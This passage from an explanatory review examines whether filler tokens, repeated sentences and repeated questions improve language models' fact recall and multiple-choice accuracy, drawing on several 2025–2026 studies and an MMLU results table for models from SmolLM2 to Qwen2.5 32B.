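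The lens's main limitation for studying interference is that it identifies the strongest number but doesn't measure the error in that number's value. A direct test would find the direction the model uses for 74 and compare the reading along that direction with and without a second lookup at the same position. The error should be larger with the second lookup, and correcting it should improve the answer.

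### Extra tokens also help recall a single fact

One-fact addition requires the model to add as well as recall a fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested questions that mostly ask for just one fact, such as the year in which Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. They replaced the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the length of the original reasoning. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated sentence on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

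To check whether the model works better in its reasoning mode whatever the text, the researchers also gave it the sentence only once. It did consistently better when the sentence was repeated, so length mattered too. On the first set of questions, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens and then declined, and it never matched the benefit of real reasoning.

*Thinking to recall*, a summary for Google Research by Gekhman and Herzig (2026), describes the extra tokens as additional passes through the model. But the researchers supplied the repeated sentence themselves, so these passes add no depth, as with other fillers.

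These questions require only one lookup, so there are no results from a second lookup to interfere. A single lookup could still activate features of wrong candidates, such as other years and other inventors, along with those of the right one. But extra positions would reduce the resulting interference only if they processed different candidates, and the experiment doesn't show that they did. Repeated reading is a simpler explanation, since the model can search for the fact again at each new position with a slightly different input.

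Other evidence suggests that finding a stored fact is often the difficult part. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 15% of facts they hadn't stored. But the models in that study used real reasoning, and its content can also help. Gekhman and colleagues found that Gemini did considerably better when given a short list of related facts from its own reasoning than when given meaningless text of similar length.

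### Do smaller models gain more?

Smaller models usually have narrower residual streams, so the interference account predicts that they should gain more from filler. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, tested this with models that had no special training on filler. They inserted spaces, line breaks, dots and other characters before the word "Answer:" in multiple-choice questions. The largest gain, 12.4 points, came from the smallest model, SmolLM2. These are the results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with spaces as filler:

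| Model | Parameters | No filler | Best score with spaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.7 billion | 40.6% | 44.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 60.0% | 57.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 65.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 78.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 82.5% | 82.7% |

The trend is irregular. The second-smallest model did worse with any number of spaces than with none. The last column shows the best result from several filler lengths, which favours filler. The models also differ in depth, training and initial accuracy as well as width. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments with trained pause tokens, the larger model gained more.

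Jang and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo 2 13B, through its training. On a set of science questions, adding 64 line breaks lowered the model's score for most of pretraining, raised it slightly near the end, and raised it by about one point during instruction tuning. The model's width stayed the same throughout, so the benefit depended on what the model had learned. From attention maps of individual examples, Jang and colleagues suggest that fillers take part in finding the answer. In one example, the fillers attended strongly to the correct option, but attention maps don't show that this attention changed the answer.

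*Think Fast* (2026) combined results from many benchmarks and found that filler had practically no effect on frontier models. Repeating the question, however, moderately helped GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models. Like filler, a repeated question adds token positions, but it also lets each token in the second copy attend to the whole question, including words that came later in the first copy. For these models, processing the question again seems to help more than adding empty positions.
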